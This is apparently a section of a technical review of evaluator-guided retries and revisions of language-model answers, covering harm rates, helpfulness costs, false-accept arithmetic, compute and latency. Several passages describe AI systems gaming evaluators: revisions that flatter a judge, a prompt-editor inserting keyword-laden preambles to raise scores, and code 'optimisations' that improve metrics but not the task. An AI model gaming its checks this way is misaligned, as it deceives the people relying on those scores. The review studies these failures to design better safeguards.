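Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a single live retry in *Statutory AI*, using French criminal law as the written policy. A classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns each request to one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud and abuse of a vulnerable person. The generator answers the request, receives the relevant articles of the penal code, explains whether its answer could lead to a violation, and then rewrites the answer once.

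The team used 1,000 adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, because current models already refuse blunt requests for harmful help. They compared their method with four rounds of critique and revision based on Constitutional AI's general principles. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

| Generator | First answer | After four revisions with general principles | After one revision with legal articles |
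|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

One revision with the articles reduced harmful answers by 52 to 59 percentage points, while four revisions with general principles reduced them by 42 to 51 points. One revision with specific guidance can evidently do better than several with vague guidance. The share of answers that remain harmful depends heavily on the generator, and more than one in five of Mistral's revised answers were still harmful.

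It is less clear that the law made the difference. The legal version also had a classifier that identified the type of harm in advance, which for Mistral meant help from a much stronger model. Its revision prompt was long and strict, and banned harmful content even in fiction. A fair test of the legal articles would give the comparison method the same classifier and the same strict prompt, and leave out only the articles. Delage and colleagues leave open whether the names of the themes alone would have been enough, but they have preliminary evidence that the full articles help, especially with weaker models.

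GPT-5 judged the answers but took no part in writing or revising them, so its safety result is more credible than a score from the evaluator that guided the revision. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found more harm in most cases but ranked the methods in the same order. Gemini was also the classifier and one of the generators, so the team rightly treats its judgments as secondary.

The evidence on usefulness is much weaker. The judges gave each revised answer a point if it was safe, but were supposed to withhold it if the answer had become evasive or empty. In all 12 combinations of judge, generator and method, the share of answers that earned a point and the share that were still harmful add up to exactly 100%. The totals would normally be lower if the judges had withheld points from safe but useless answers, so either every safe revision was useful enough or the usefulness rule had no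 effect on the scores.

Delage and colleagues report that the judges often attributed success to identifying and refusing the harmful part of a request. That may well be the right response to these prompts, but giving the same refusal every time would have scored 0% harmful. The experiment included no ordinary requests, so it couldn't measure the advantage revision could have over a fixed refusal, or how often the same strict prompt would turn a good answer into a lecture on criminal law. The team found replies from early versions of the method almost rude, so the final prompt requires empathy.

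### When the generator misses the harm

Smaller models have more trouble with the critique. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) removed the tendency to refuse from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by suppressing one direction in their activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and revised them once.

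The two models based on Llama improved most. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved much less, usually because their critiques missed the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective, so a retry could have given the user more dangerous instructions than the first draft did.

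Llama 3.1 often recognised the harm in its answer but added warnings instead of removing the instructions. If the finance assistant did this with the request about an elderly relative's bank account, it would explain how to move the money and add that doing so may be illegal. An evaluator that looks for signs of caution might give that answer a higher score, even though a thief could use it just as easily.

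The method for removing refusals may have caused some of these failures. It lowered Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The modified model almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, yet it could still classify harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. An unmodified Qwen might have written better critiques. A small evaluator may also do better when choosing from a list of specific violations than when answering an open question about whether a draft is ethical.

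Chacón Menke and Phan's critique prompt listed the kinds of harm explicitly and recommended a refusal only "if necessary". In their trials, this wording kept models from flagging and changing harmless answers. However, the main experiment used only harmful requests, and the revision prompt told the models to refuse them politely. The experiment's successes therefore mostly show that a model can tell from its own critique that it should decline.

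Feedback from other models may help when the generator fails to detect its own mistakes. In *RedDebate* (2025), several models criticised each other's answers and kept a memory of earlier errors. This reduced unsafe answers more than a self-critique method modelled on Constitutional AI. The two methods differ in both the source of feedback and the use of memory, so an operator who adds only a second model may not get the full benefit.

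### What revision costs in helpfulness

RAIL Guard provides the most direct evidence on the trade-off between higher scores and useful answers. Verma and colleagues started with 4,276 answers from four commercial models, of which 426 scored below the threshold of 7 out of 10. They tried three ways of raising the failed answers to the threshold, with up to three further attempts each. GPT-5.2 separately rated the usefulness of each result from 1 to 5, and the original failed answers averaged 4.70.

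| Method | Passed, all eight qualities | Passed, five fixable qualities | Average final score | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Original generator revises with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 6.71 | 4.78 |
| Separate safety model revises with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 7.24 | 3.65 |

Verma and colleagues emphasise the difference between pass rates of 96.9% and 49.1%, but those two methods differ in both the feedback and the model that writes the new answer. When the original generator wrote the new answer in both cases, feedback raised the pass rate by only 11 points, from 49.1% to 60.3%. The other 37 points came with a separate safety model, which was instructed to satisfy all eight qualities that the evaluator scores. That model also made the answers 22.3% less useful. Its answers were less similar to the drafts than the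 original generator's revisions were, which suggests that it rewrote freely to meet the standard.

Revision by the original generator looks like the better compromise. Its answers were slightly more useful than the failed drafts and did not differ significantly in usefulness from redraws (p = 0.177). But the gain over redrawing was modest, about seven points on the five fixable qualities, and the two methods ended with almost the same average score, just below the threshold.

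These figures reflect up to three attempts. Both forms of revision took a median of two rounds, so a limit of one round would have stopped at least half of the cases before their final result.

Most of the original answers fell short on the other three qualities, the structural ones: 93.0% on transparency, 92.8% on accountability and 82.5% on inclusivity. The evaluator checks for features such as cited sources, an audit trail and a range of perspectives, which ordinary chatbot answers seldom have. Revision improved none of these scores and lowered the one for accountability. The separate safety model still passed 96.9% of drafts because the threshold applies to the overall score, where gains in safety or privacy can offset low scores on other qualities.

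A failure rate above 90% may also mean that the standard doesn't suit the answers. A short reply to a customer about a late parcel, for example, doesn't need an audit trail. If nearly every draft fails a test, an operator should check whether the policy requires what the test measures before spending money on retries.

GPT-5.2, which rated the answers' usefulness, was not the evaluator that guided and passed the revisions, but it was one of the four generators. No human judged the results, and Verma and colleagues, who work for the company that distributes the software, recommend that a future study compare the software's scores with expert opinion. They also found that revision had made the answer worse in 21 (about one in eight) of the 169 drafts that still failed after the original generator revised them.

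The experiment provides little evidence about whether revision makes dangerous answers safer. Only 0.9% of the original answers failed on safety, and 175 of the 426 failed drafts were computer code. Most of the successful revisions therefore fixed problems with reliability, helpfulness and similar qualities. The results are better evidence for retrying an answer like the false claim about bond funds than for retrying a response to a request to rob a relative.

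### Corrections to harmless questions

A comparison by IBM researchers gives a better idea of how safety revisions affect ordinary answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as correctors of answers by three base models, which had received no training in following instructions or avoiding harm. Three of the correctors were *aligners*, models trained specifically to improve another model's answers. The other two were ordinary instruction-following versions of Llama and Mistral.

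Two panels compared each corrected answer with the original. The first was made up of three language models that checked only for harmful content, and the second of three reward models, which score an answer's overall quality. The table shows how often each panel preferred the correction on SafeRLHF, a set of prompts about harmful subjects, and on RewardBench 2, which draws on prompts that people have sent to chatbots.

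| Corrector | SafeRLHF, harm only | SafeRLHF, overall quality | RewardBench 2, harm only | RewardBench 2, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite aligner | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 92.5% |
| Llama | 98.7% | 96.8% | 96.6% | 77.1% |
| W2S aligner | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.2% | 73.3% |
| Mistral | 91.6% | 90.2% | 93.1% | 78.4% |
| Ethical aligner | 61.4% | 51.4% | 34.9% | 22.5% |

On the harmful subjects, most corrections won by a similar margin with both panels. On the chatbot prompts, every corrector did noticeably worse when the panel considered overall quality. The win rate of Llama's corrections, for example, fell from 96.6% to 77.1%. Checking only for harm can therefore miss a loss of quality, which is greatest on the kind of request most users send.

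The two correctors at opposite ends of the table also differ in which answers they rewrite. The Granite aligner first checks whether an answer is harmful and changes only the answers it flags. The ethical aligner substantially changed nearly every answer, including the harmless ones. On a test in which fewer than a fifth of the answers were harmful, it treated more than 80% of the harmless ones as needing correction. This comparison is the best evidence in these studies for revising only after a failed check, although the two models also differ in other ways.

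Granite's win rate also doesn't show how many harmful answers it misses. On BeaverTails, a set of answers that people have labelled for harm, it flagged 67% of the harmful ones and would have left the rest unchanged. The correctors were also compared with base models, which are easy to beat because they often ramble or fail to answer at all. The members of each panel agreed only weakly with each other.

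### Revising an action

AI agents can also do harm through their actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. Verma and colleagues tested the same four models as agents in 400 scenarios. Without a check, the agents took an unsafe action in 10.6% of runs. The rate fell to 7.7% when an evaluator reviewed each proposed action and could block it, and to 7.1% when the agent could also revise its plan after a block.

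The complete system reduced unsafe actions by a third, but almost all of the reduction came from the check. The additional improvement from revising the plan could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.614), and the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 70.8% to 71.3%. None of the 31 revised plans replaced one unsafe action with another. In this test, retrying after a block seems to have been fairly harmless but not very useful, although 31 revisions are too few to rule out an occasional bad one.

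### Recovery without a request to revise

If models returned to safe behaviour by themselves, a retry would matter less in long conversations. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for such recoveries in 597 conversations in which master's students tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Italian model misbehave. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, found unsafe answers in 202 conversations. The model later gave a safe answer in 87 of those (43%), but then stayed safe for fewer than four turns on average.

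No system withheld the unsafe answers or told the model that they had failed, so this was not a test of a controlled retry. A "recovery" might only mean that the student had asked something harmless. Students also tended to move to a new task after a successful attack, which gave the model fewer chances to recover. The figures also depend on the classifier. A larger version of Llama Guard detected recoveries in only 34% of the unsafe conversations, and the two versions matched human labels on about 70% and 77% of conversations. Still, the results give little reason to expect a small model to correct itself unprompted.

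Developers can train models to recover from mistakes in the middle of their reasoning. According to *Self-ReSET* (2026), earlier work found that reinforcement learning does this better than training models to imitate prepared recoveries, because the mistakes in the prepared examples differ from the model's own. Experiments with SCoRe on mathematics and programming suggested the same.

### A safer answer or a refusal

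The system can refuse a harmful request immediately, so the case for revision depends on failed drafts from ordinary requests. Suppose 100 drafts fail and, as in the earlier illustration, 20 of them come from attackers. Refusing all 100 requests immediately blocks the 20 harmful answers but also disappoints 80 ordinary users.

The experiment with French law gives a rough estimate of how often harmful answers stay harmful after revision. Assuming revision never made a safe answer harmful there, about 6% of Gemini's harmful answers and about 27% of Mistral's stayed harmful. At those rates, one revision would leave about one of the 20 answers harmful with Gemini and about five with Mistral. A second evaluation that caught 80% of these would reduce the numbers to about 0.2 and 1.1. The real numbers could be higher, since harm that survives a revision may be harder to spot.

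In return, up to 80 people might get a proper answer, though none of these studies measured how many would. The experiments with French law and with small models used only harmful requests, and RAIL Guard's own evaluator counted its successes. Azmat and colleagues included ordinary requests, but their panels only compared each correction with a base model's answer, which doesn't show whether the correction was good. With a strong generator, the tradeoff looks good for a finance assistant, where most failures are careless advice, but bad for a service where a single harmful answer could lead to someone's death.

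An operator can also limit revision to doubtful cases. *SafeBehavior* (2025) uses two thresholds to accept clearly safe drafts, reject clearly unsafe ones and revise only those in between. Its revision prompt includes the user's request, the safety policy and the draft, which helps the generator keep the answer relevant but also exposes it to the attacker's words again. The method relies on the evaluator to score doubtful drafts between the two thresholds. If the evaluator scores a dangerous draft as clearly safe, the system accepts it without revision.

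To find out whether revision improves answers or only replaces them with refusals, an operator needs a test set with ordinary requests as well as harmful ones. It should include drafts with a repairable fault and good drafts that the evaluator wrongly failed. People, or a model that had no part in the revision, can then sort the results into useful and safe, safe but useless, and harmful. If nearly all the safe results on ordinary requests are useless, revision is mostly producing refusals, which the system could return without a second model call.

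## How the retry limit changes what gets past the evaluator

Each retry gives the evaluator another chance to pass a bad draft. How much that matters depends on whether drafts fail by chance or because of something in the request.

### Drafts that fail by chance

The simplest case is a system that redraws, with the same chance of a bad draft each time. Let *b* be the share of drafts that are bad. The evaluator passes bad drafts at a rate a_b, its false-accept rate, and good drafts at a rate a_g. A draft is then both bad and accepted with probability b·a_b, and both good and accepted with probability (1 − b)·a_g. The share of accepted drafts that are bad is

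b·a_b / (b·a_b + (1 − b)·a_g)

If 10% of drafts are bad and the evaluator passes 10% of bad drafts and 95% of good ones, about 1.2% of accepted answers are bad, whatever the retry limit. Every redraw starts from the original request, so an answer accepted on the fifth attempt is no more likely to be bad than one accepted on the first. A higher limit only increases the share of requests that get an answer, which in this example rises from 86.5% with one attempt to 98.2% with two.

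### Requests that always produce a bad draft

Now suppose that every draft for a request is bad, perhaps because an attack works every time or because the generator has learned something false. Further attempts cannot find a good draft. The evaluator rejects all *N* attempts with probability (1 − a_b)^N, so the chance that at least one bad draft gets through is

1 − (1 − a_b)^N

If every attempt is bad and the evaluator has an independent 10% chance of accepting each one, the chance that the user gets a bad answer is 10% with one attempt, 19% with two and 27% with three. With no limit on attempts, the user is certain to get one eventually.

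Most services receive both kinds of request. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 requests are ordinary ones, for which 10% of drafts are bad, and the other 100 are hard ones, for which all drafts are bad. The evaluator is the same as before. The table shows what happens to these requests over four attempts, with counts rounded to whole numbers.

| Attempt | Requests still unanswered | Hard requests among them | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Bad share of answers accepted |
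|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 10% | 770 | 19 | 2.4% |
| Second | 212 | 43% | 104 | 10 | 9% |
| Third | 97 | 83% | 14 | 8 | 37% |
| Fourth | 75 | 97% | 2 | 7 | 79% |

The evaluator is no worse on the third attempt than on the first, but by then five in six of the remaining requests are hard, because ordinary requests usually pass early and hard ones keep failing.

The share of bad answers among all delivered answers rises more slowly, from 2.4% after one attempt to 3.2% after two and 4.1% after three, so an operator who tracks only that share could miss how poor the last attempts are. The second attempt delivers about ten good answers for each bad one, the third fewer than two, and the fourth about one good answer for every four bad ones. An operator who thinks a bad answer does five times as much harm as a good answer does good should therefore allow one retry but not two. At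 20 times as much harm as good, even one retry is too many.

These results depend on how common hard requests are. If hard requests make up 1% of all requests instead of 10%, the bad share is 1.3% on the first attempt, 1.9% on the second and 6% on the third.

Operators can look for this pattern without labelling any answers by comparing the pass rate from one attempt to the next. If redraws fail only by chance, the rate should stay about the same. In the mixed example, it falls from 79% to 54% and then to 23%. A fall like that suggests the later attempts mostly go to requests that the generator cannot answer well.

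### The same pattern in programming tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programs written by language models. They used the small set of tests that comes with each HumanEval problem as the evaluator, and a larger set of hidden tests to identify programs that had passed but were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems quickly and mostly hard ones remained. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama models, a difference the researchers could not explain.

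Their mathematical model also divides problems into easy and hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the problems were easy. Llama solved the easy ones 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The evaluator passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values imply that 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

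If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is ten times the benefit, the system should not answer at all. These calculations ignore the cost of computing, so the limit comes entirely from the evaluator's mistakes. In their experiments, Stroebl and colleagues found that five attempts or fewer were best for all four models they examined when the harm was four times the benefit.

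They also found that weaker models wrote more of the wrong programs that passed. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by a strong model. An operator with a weak generator may therefore gain more from a better model than from a higher retry limit.

Their evaluator never rejected a correct program, but a language model judging prudence or fairness would sometimes reject a good answer. These false alarms would send more ordinary requests to later attempts, so the answers accepted there would include more good ones. The later figures would improve only because the evaluator had rejected good drafts earlier.

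### More votes instead of fewer attempts

Watts and Sokol place no limit on redraws and instead try to lower the false-accept rate by having several copies of an evaluator vote on each draft. They tested this on the password prompt and on a maths problem that GPT-4o mini almost always solved at first. A scripted user then insisted on a particular wrong answer, and the model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials.

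With six evaluators, the share of bad answers fell from 62% to 15.6% on the maths problem and from 22% to 3.2% on the password prompt. To deliver 1,000 answers in each test, the system needed 2,405 drafts for the maths problem and 1,137 for the password prompt.

A single evaluator approved 20.6% of the wrong maths answers and 72.9% of the right ones. By the formula for redraws, about 32% of the maths answers accepted by one evaluator would have been wrong, so voting roughly halved the failure rate. On the password prompt, the formula gives a failure rate of 5.2% for one evaluator, and the gain from voting was smaller.

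The paper gives the rule as four approvals out of six, but its numbers fit a threshold of three. With three approvals, its formula gives 15.5% for the maths problem and 2.2% for the password, which are exactly the predictions Watts and Sokol report. With four, it gives 3.7% and 0.4%. The system probably accepted drafts with three approvals, in which case the stated rule might have done considerably better than the published results.

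Voting works less well if evaluators approve some bad drafts more often than others. The simple formula gives every bad draft the same chance of approval, but the most persuasive ones collect the most votes and make up a growing share of what gets through. Watts and Sokol therefore made a second estimate that gives each sampled draft its own approval rate. For the password prompt, it predicted 4.2% bad answers, and the measured rate was 3.2%.

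This is also why their guarantee requires some safe output to be approved more often than any unsafe one. Suppose an evaluator approves good answers 90% of the time but approves one smooth falsehood 95% of the time, and the generator writes that falsehood once in 1,000 drafts. With a single evaluator, the falsehood makes up about 0.1% of accepted answers. If 100 evaluators must all approve, it makes up 18%, and with 150 it makes up 77%, because each added evaluator rejects a larger share of the good answers than of the falsehoods.

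Nobody is likely to use 150 evaluators, but Watts and Sokol extend their curves to failure rates of one in a trillion, using samples of 100 and 50 drafts. If 1% of the generator's drafts are bad in a particular way, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Each of the two tests also used a single request, and the generator sometimes answered both requests well. If every draft for a request is bad, extra votes only delay the false accept, so a system with voting still needs a retry limit.

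### Why revisions do not follow the same formula

The formulas assume that the false-accept rate is the same on every attempt. That is reasonable for redraws but not for revisions, because the feedback indicates what the evaluator rewards. The generator may use it to remove a fault or to make the fault harder for the evaluator to detect.

Suppose that a bad first draft passes the evaluator 10% of the time, but a bad revision passes 30% of the time because it has the tone and disclaimers specified in the feedback. If the model produces only bad answers to a request, one gets through 37% of the time when the model can revise once, compared with 19% when it instead writes a new draft without seeing the feedback.

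Revision can let more bad answers through than redrawing, even if it repairs more drafts. In the mixed example, 90 hard requests reach the second attempt, and redrawing gives nine of them a bad answer and none a good one. If revision instead repaired half of these drafts and the evaluator passed 30% of the others, about 43 users would get a good answer and 13 or 14 would get a bad one. The operator cannot predict this from the evaluator's performance on first drafts, so people have to label a sample of the revisions it accepted.

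*Reward hacking* is when a system's score rises because it exploits faults in the scoring, not because its work improves. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen through feedback alone, without training. Over five rounds, one copy of a model scored each of 23 college application essays and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. People with a humanities background scored every version using the same written criteria, without seeing earlier versions of that essay.

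When GPT-3.5 both wrote and evaluated the essays, the evaluator's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The human and model scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after a single revision or fell in later rounds. This somewhat supports a limit of one retry, although the sample was small and the models are now old. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human scores for its essays rose towards the end.

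Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without the conversation that had produced it, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation was greatest when the evaluator and the generator were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was not statistically significant when they were given different numbers. An operator should therefore run the second evaluation as a new call, without the first draft or the feedback on it. Conductor's evaluator already works roughly this way.

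In some newer systems, scores rose without the work getting better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a loop in which one model edited another model's prompt. The evaluator gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the editing model had the other model begin every explanation with a meaningless fixed preamble full of them, and the scores rose. In an earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues studied agents that repeatedly rewrote code to make it faster. In 73.8% of the optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the measured score improved but performance on the real task did not.

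These loops optimise against one score for many rounds, so they have far more opportunity to exploit it than a single retry does. They are better evidence against revising until a draft passes than against revising once.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of exploiting an evaluator: training a model, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting a prompt that the system keeps using. Wahi finds no universal ranking of their risks, because the behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring fault lies. Redraws and revisions probably differ in a similar way, since feedback can lead the generator to scoring faults that its ordinary drafts would almost never reach.

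### Code security over repeated revisions

Programmers often ask a model to improve the same code several times, and automatic tools can count at least some of the security faults this introduces. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave GPT-4o ten secure programs and asked it to revise each one ten times. The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each in the first rounds, 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the last three.

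The paper's main result is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This increase cannot be relative to the original programs, which had no known vulnerabilities, so the counts by round are easier to interpret.

No evaluator decided whether these programs needed revision, so the experiment mainly measures how often a model damages good work. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, while requests to improve security led to 38. Even the security requests, which are closest to a controlled retry, introduced faults, for example when the model replaced a standard encryption function with its own version. A false alarm from a security evaluator could introduce the same kind of fault.

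Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied a loop in which Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configuration files for cloud services and an evaluator, a program called Checkov, tested the files against security rules. The models received a list of the failures and revised the files up to five times. The researchers looked for regressions, in which a file passed a rule before a revision and failed it afterwards.

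Agyekum and Santos found a regression in 13.8% of the runs by their broad count and in 3.3% by their strict count. The counts differ because one rule can apply to several parts of a file. If two storage units are encrypted and a revision leaves one of them unencrypted, only the broad count includes the loss. But the broad count also includes a file that passes a rule in one place and fails it in another, even if the revision changed neither. Agyekum and Santos consider the strict figure more defensible. The true rate is probably between the two.

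The average share of rules passed was 73.2% for first drafts, 74.7% after one revision, 81.7% after two and 83.1% after three. Further revisions barely changed it, and the researchers recommend stopping at three. The first revision added only 1.5 of the 9.9 percentage points gained over three, which is evidence against a limit of one for this kind of task. However, a run ended once its file passed every rule, and some first drafts were too malformed for Checkov to test, so each average covers a different set of files.

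Revisions with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. This supports Conductor's instruction to apply the repair and change nothing else, although larger changes may also have been a response to harder problems.

The study used Checkov both to guide the revisions and to measure the results, so it could not detect faults that Checkov misses. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) examined such faults in 96 sequences of revisions by GPT-4o. Rejecting any revision in which a scanner finds a new vulnerability does not fully protect the code, because scanners search for known dangerous patterns. A revision can make code less safe by deleting a check on user input, which leaves no such pattern to find.

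Agyekum and Santos cite a rise in these hidden losses from 12.5% to 20.8% when a scanner controlled which revisions went through, possibly because the scanner blocks visible faults and lets invisible ones accumulate. The paper's own method, which also protects security-critical code from deletion, reduced the rate to 2.1%.

Chat answers can lose protective content in the same way. A revision might remove a false claim about bond funds together with a correct warning about fees, and an evaluator that checks only for forbidden content would pass it. Comparing the revision with the first draft can reveal the loss, but an evaluator that sees both may also give a higher score to a revision that only looks improved. Running the comparison as a separate check is safer.

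Truthfulness may be particularly hard to improve by repeated revision. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 18.3% on code and 16.8% on maths but only 3.8% on truthfulness, where fabricated content accounted for more than half of the rule violations. These results call for caution because the paper gives the share of tasks that reached a stable result as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

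### Up to 128 attempts with the same evaluator

Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, measured how an evaluator's results change when the number of attempts becomes very large. He collected 128 answers to each of 421 programming questions from three versions of a small Qwen model. A much larger Qwen model judged every answer by reading it alongside a correct solution, and Fetanat also ran the programs against tests. He then calculated how often at least one answer would succeed with fewer attempts. The answers were independent, so the results apply to redraws rather than revisions.

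Two of the three versions were damaged. About two-thirds of their answers contained code that Python could not parse, and most of the errors were extra closing brackets. The table gives the results for one of these damaged versions.

| Attempts allowed | Evaluator approves at least one answer | At least one answer passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.1% | 11.4% |
| 32 | 94.0% | 24.7% |
| 128 | 96.4% | 28.3% |

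With one attempt, the undamaged version scored 16 points higher than the damaged one on the evaluator. With 128 attempts, that gap shrank to 0.7 points, while the gap on the tests stayed at about 16. A system that counts a request as successful once any draft passes can therefore hide a serious fault in its generator, and a higher retry limit makes the fault harder to detect.

The test results make the evaluator look worse than it was. Many of the questions did not give the function name that the tests required, so correct programs could fail. When Fetanat supplied the names to the undamaged version in a separate run, its success rate with 128 attempts on those questions rose from 12.5% to 79.4%.

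But this problem doesn't affect the syntax errors, because code that Python cannot read cannot run. The evaluator approved 60.6% of such answers from the damaged version. Counting only approved answers that Python could read reduced that version's score at 128 attempts from 96.4% to 66.5%. A syntax check before the language-model evaluator would have caught all of these errors using very little compute.

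The cause of the damage is unknown. The results are not evidence of reward hacking, because the two damaged versions had the same fault even though one was trained to satisfy the evaluator and the other was trained with real tests.

### How noise can look like repair

The evaluator in that study made many mistakes but was very consistent. When Fetanat had it rejudge answers from the undamaged version, it gave the same verdict at least 99.7% of the time. Other evaluators are noisy, so they can pass a text on one reading and fail it on the next.

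Noise in the evaluator can make a retry seem useful when it changes nothing. Suppose a draft close to the threshold has a 60% chance of passing each evaluation. If it fails the first and the generator returns the same text as its revision, that text still has a 60% chance of passing the second. Over many such drafts, the operator would record a 60% repair rate even though the generator had repaired nothing.

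This can happen even when the generator changes the text. A retry starts only after a low score, and some low scores are due to bad luck, so the next score will tend to be higher even if the revision is no better. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also affects a system that delivers the higher-scoring of two drafts, as SAFi's June rule can, because the higher score may reflect luck as well as quality.

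To measure how much revision raises the pass rate, an operator can take a sample of failed drafts, have the generator revise them, and then evaluate the revisions and re-evaluate the original drafts. If 70% of the revisions pass and 25% of the original drafts do, revision has raised the pass rate by 45 percentage points, not 70. Even that gain may come from revisions that are more likely to pass without being any better.

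Repeated evaluation also shows whether the evaluator's mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose it passes 20% of bad drafts. If every bad draft has a 20% chance of passing each reading, a majority vote over five readings reduces the false-accept rate to about 6%. But if the evaluator always passes the same fifth of bad drafts and always fails the rest, more readings won't change the rate, and the operator needs an evaluator that makes different mistakes.

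A second evaluator is most useful on second drafts, because so many of them come from hard requests. In the mixed example, the first evaluator passed ten bad answers and 104 good ones on the second attempt. Suppose a second evaluator must also approve these drafts, and it passes 95% of the good ones. If it catches 90% of the bad drafts that the first evaluator missed, one bad answer gets through, and the bad share falls from 9% to 1%. If the two evaluators miss many of the same bad drafts and the second catches only half, the bad share is about 5%. In both cases, the second evaluator's rejections cause about five users to lose a good answer.

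The second evaluator should not write the feedback or share its verdicts with the generator, since the generator could then start tailoring its outputs to both evaluators. A different model is likely to be more independent of the first evaluator than another copy of it, and a mechanical test may be more independent still if the rule can be checked that way.

The operator also needs some human ratings that the loop doesn't use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the evaluator's scores next to expert ratings from the start and tracking how closely they agree. If the average score rises while agreement weakens, the higher scores are no longer good evidence of better answers. The book's example is a 2022 experiment in which a separate measure of quality rose, peaked and then fell while the score the system was optimising kept rising.

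It also recommends checking the threshold by measuring what share of good and bad outputs pass. For a controlled retry, the operator should measure these rates separately for first drafts and revisions, using drafts that weren't used to adjust the evaluator. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an evaluator agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

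## What a retry costs and what to do when it fails

Suppose that evaluating a draft takes 0.3 times as much compute as generating one, and that 78% of drafts pass. Without a retry, the system generates and evaluates one draft per request, which takes as much compute as 1.3 generations. With one retry, the 22% of requests whose first draft fails take another 1.3, so the average rises to about 1.59. Generating new drafts until one passes would take an average of 1.3 / 0.78, or about 1.67, which is only 5% more than with one retry.

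Limiting the model to one retry mainly bounds the worst case. For requests whose drafts pass only 10% of the time, allowing one retry uses the equivalent of 2.47 generations on average, while unlimited redraws use 13. With the limit, no request can use more than 2.6.

It can also matter for the average, because the requests behind a 78% pass rate may include a group of hard ones. If drafts pass 95% of the time on 80% of requests and 10% of the time on the other 20%, the overall pass rate is still 78%, and the average with one retry is still 1.59. But with unlimited redraws the average rises to 3.69, and the hard requests account for 70% of that.

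The compute needed for an evaluation varies widely. Watts and Sokol put it at 0.293 of a generation on their maths problem and 1.41 generations on the password prompt, where a second model call had to turn each evaluator's reasoning into a yes or no. At 1.41, a request takes as much compute as 2.41 generations before any retry and 2.94 with one. Halving the compute for the evaluation would then save more than removing the retry, because the system evaluates every request but retries only a few. For this reason, Conductor uses a smaller model for its checks.

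### Extra tokens

The simple calculation uses the same price for a revision as for a first draft, so it omits the cost of the revision's longer prompt and the evaluator's feedback. According to *Sample More, Reflect Less*, output tokens dominate the price of commercial models, so a long critique will usually cost more than a long prompt.

*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) tested a locally run model that reviewed its own answer in a second call. The two calls together used 1.4 times as many tokens as a direct answer on school maths and 2.7 times as many on programming, where the second call fixed four programs and broke 51. Another version skipped the second call when a confidence check indicated it was unnecessary, which happened on 163 of 164 programs. This version used slightly fewer tokens than the direct answer and was just as accurate.

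Revision can still use fewer tokens than redrawing. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, it saved 11% to 54% of the tokens, but that was with up to five attempts, so the saving from a single retry could be quite different.

### Delay

A revision cannot start until the evaluator has evaluated the first draft. Redraws can run in parallel, so an operator could shorten the wait by generating and evaluating two drafts at once. In the opening example, that would use 2.6 generations on every request instead of an average of 1.59.

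Most of the delay comes from generating text. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) measured about 115 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 244 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. At those speeds, Opus takes 3.5 seconds to write a 400-token answer, and Haiku takes 0.4 seconds to write 100 tokens of feedback on it. One attempt with feedback therefore takes about 3.9 seconds, and a second brings the total to 7.8.

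An evaluator that returns only a verdict is much faster than one that also writes feedback. The one in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) outputs a single token and took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds. An operator could run an evaluator like this on every draft and ask a language model for feedback only when a draft fails.

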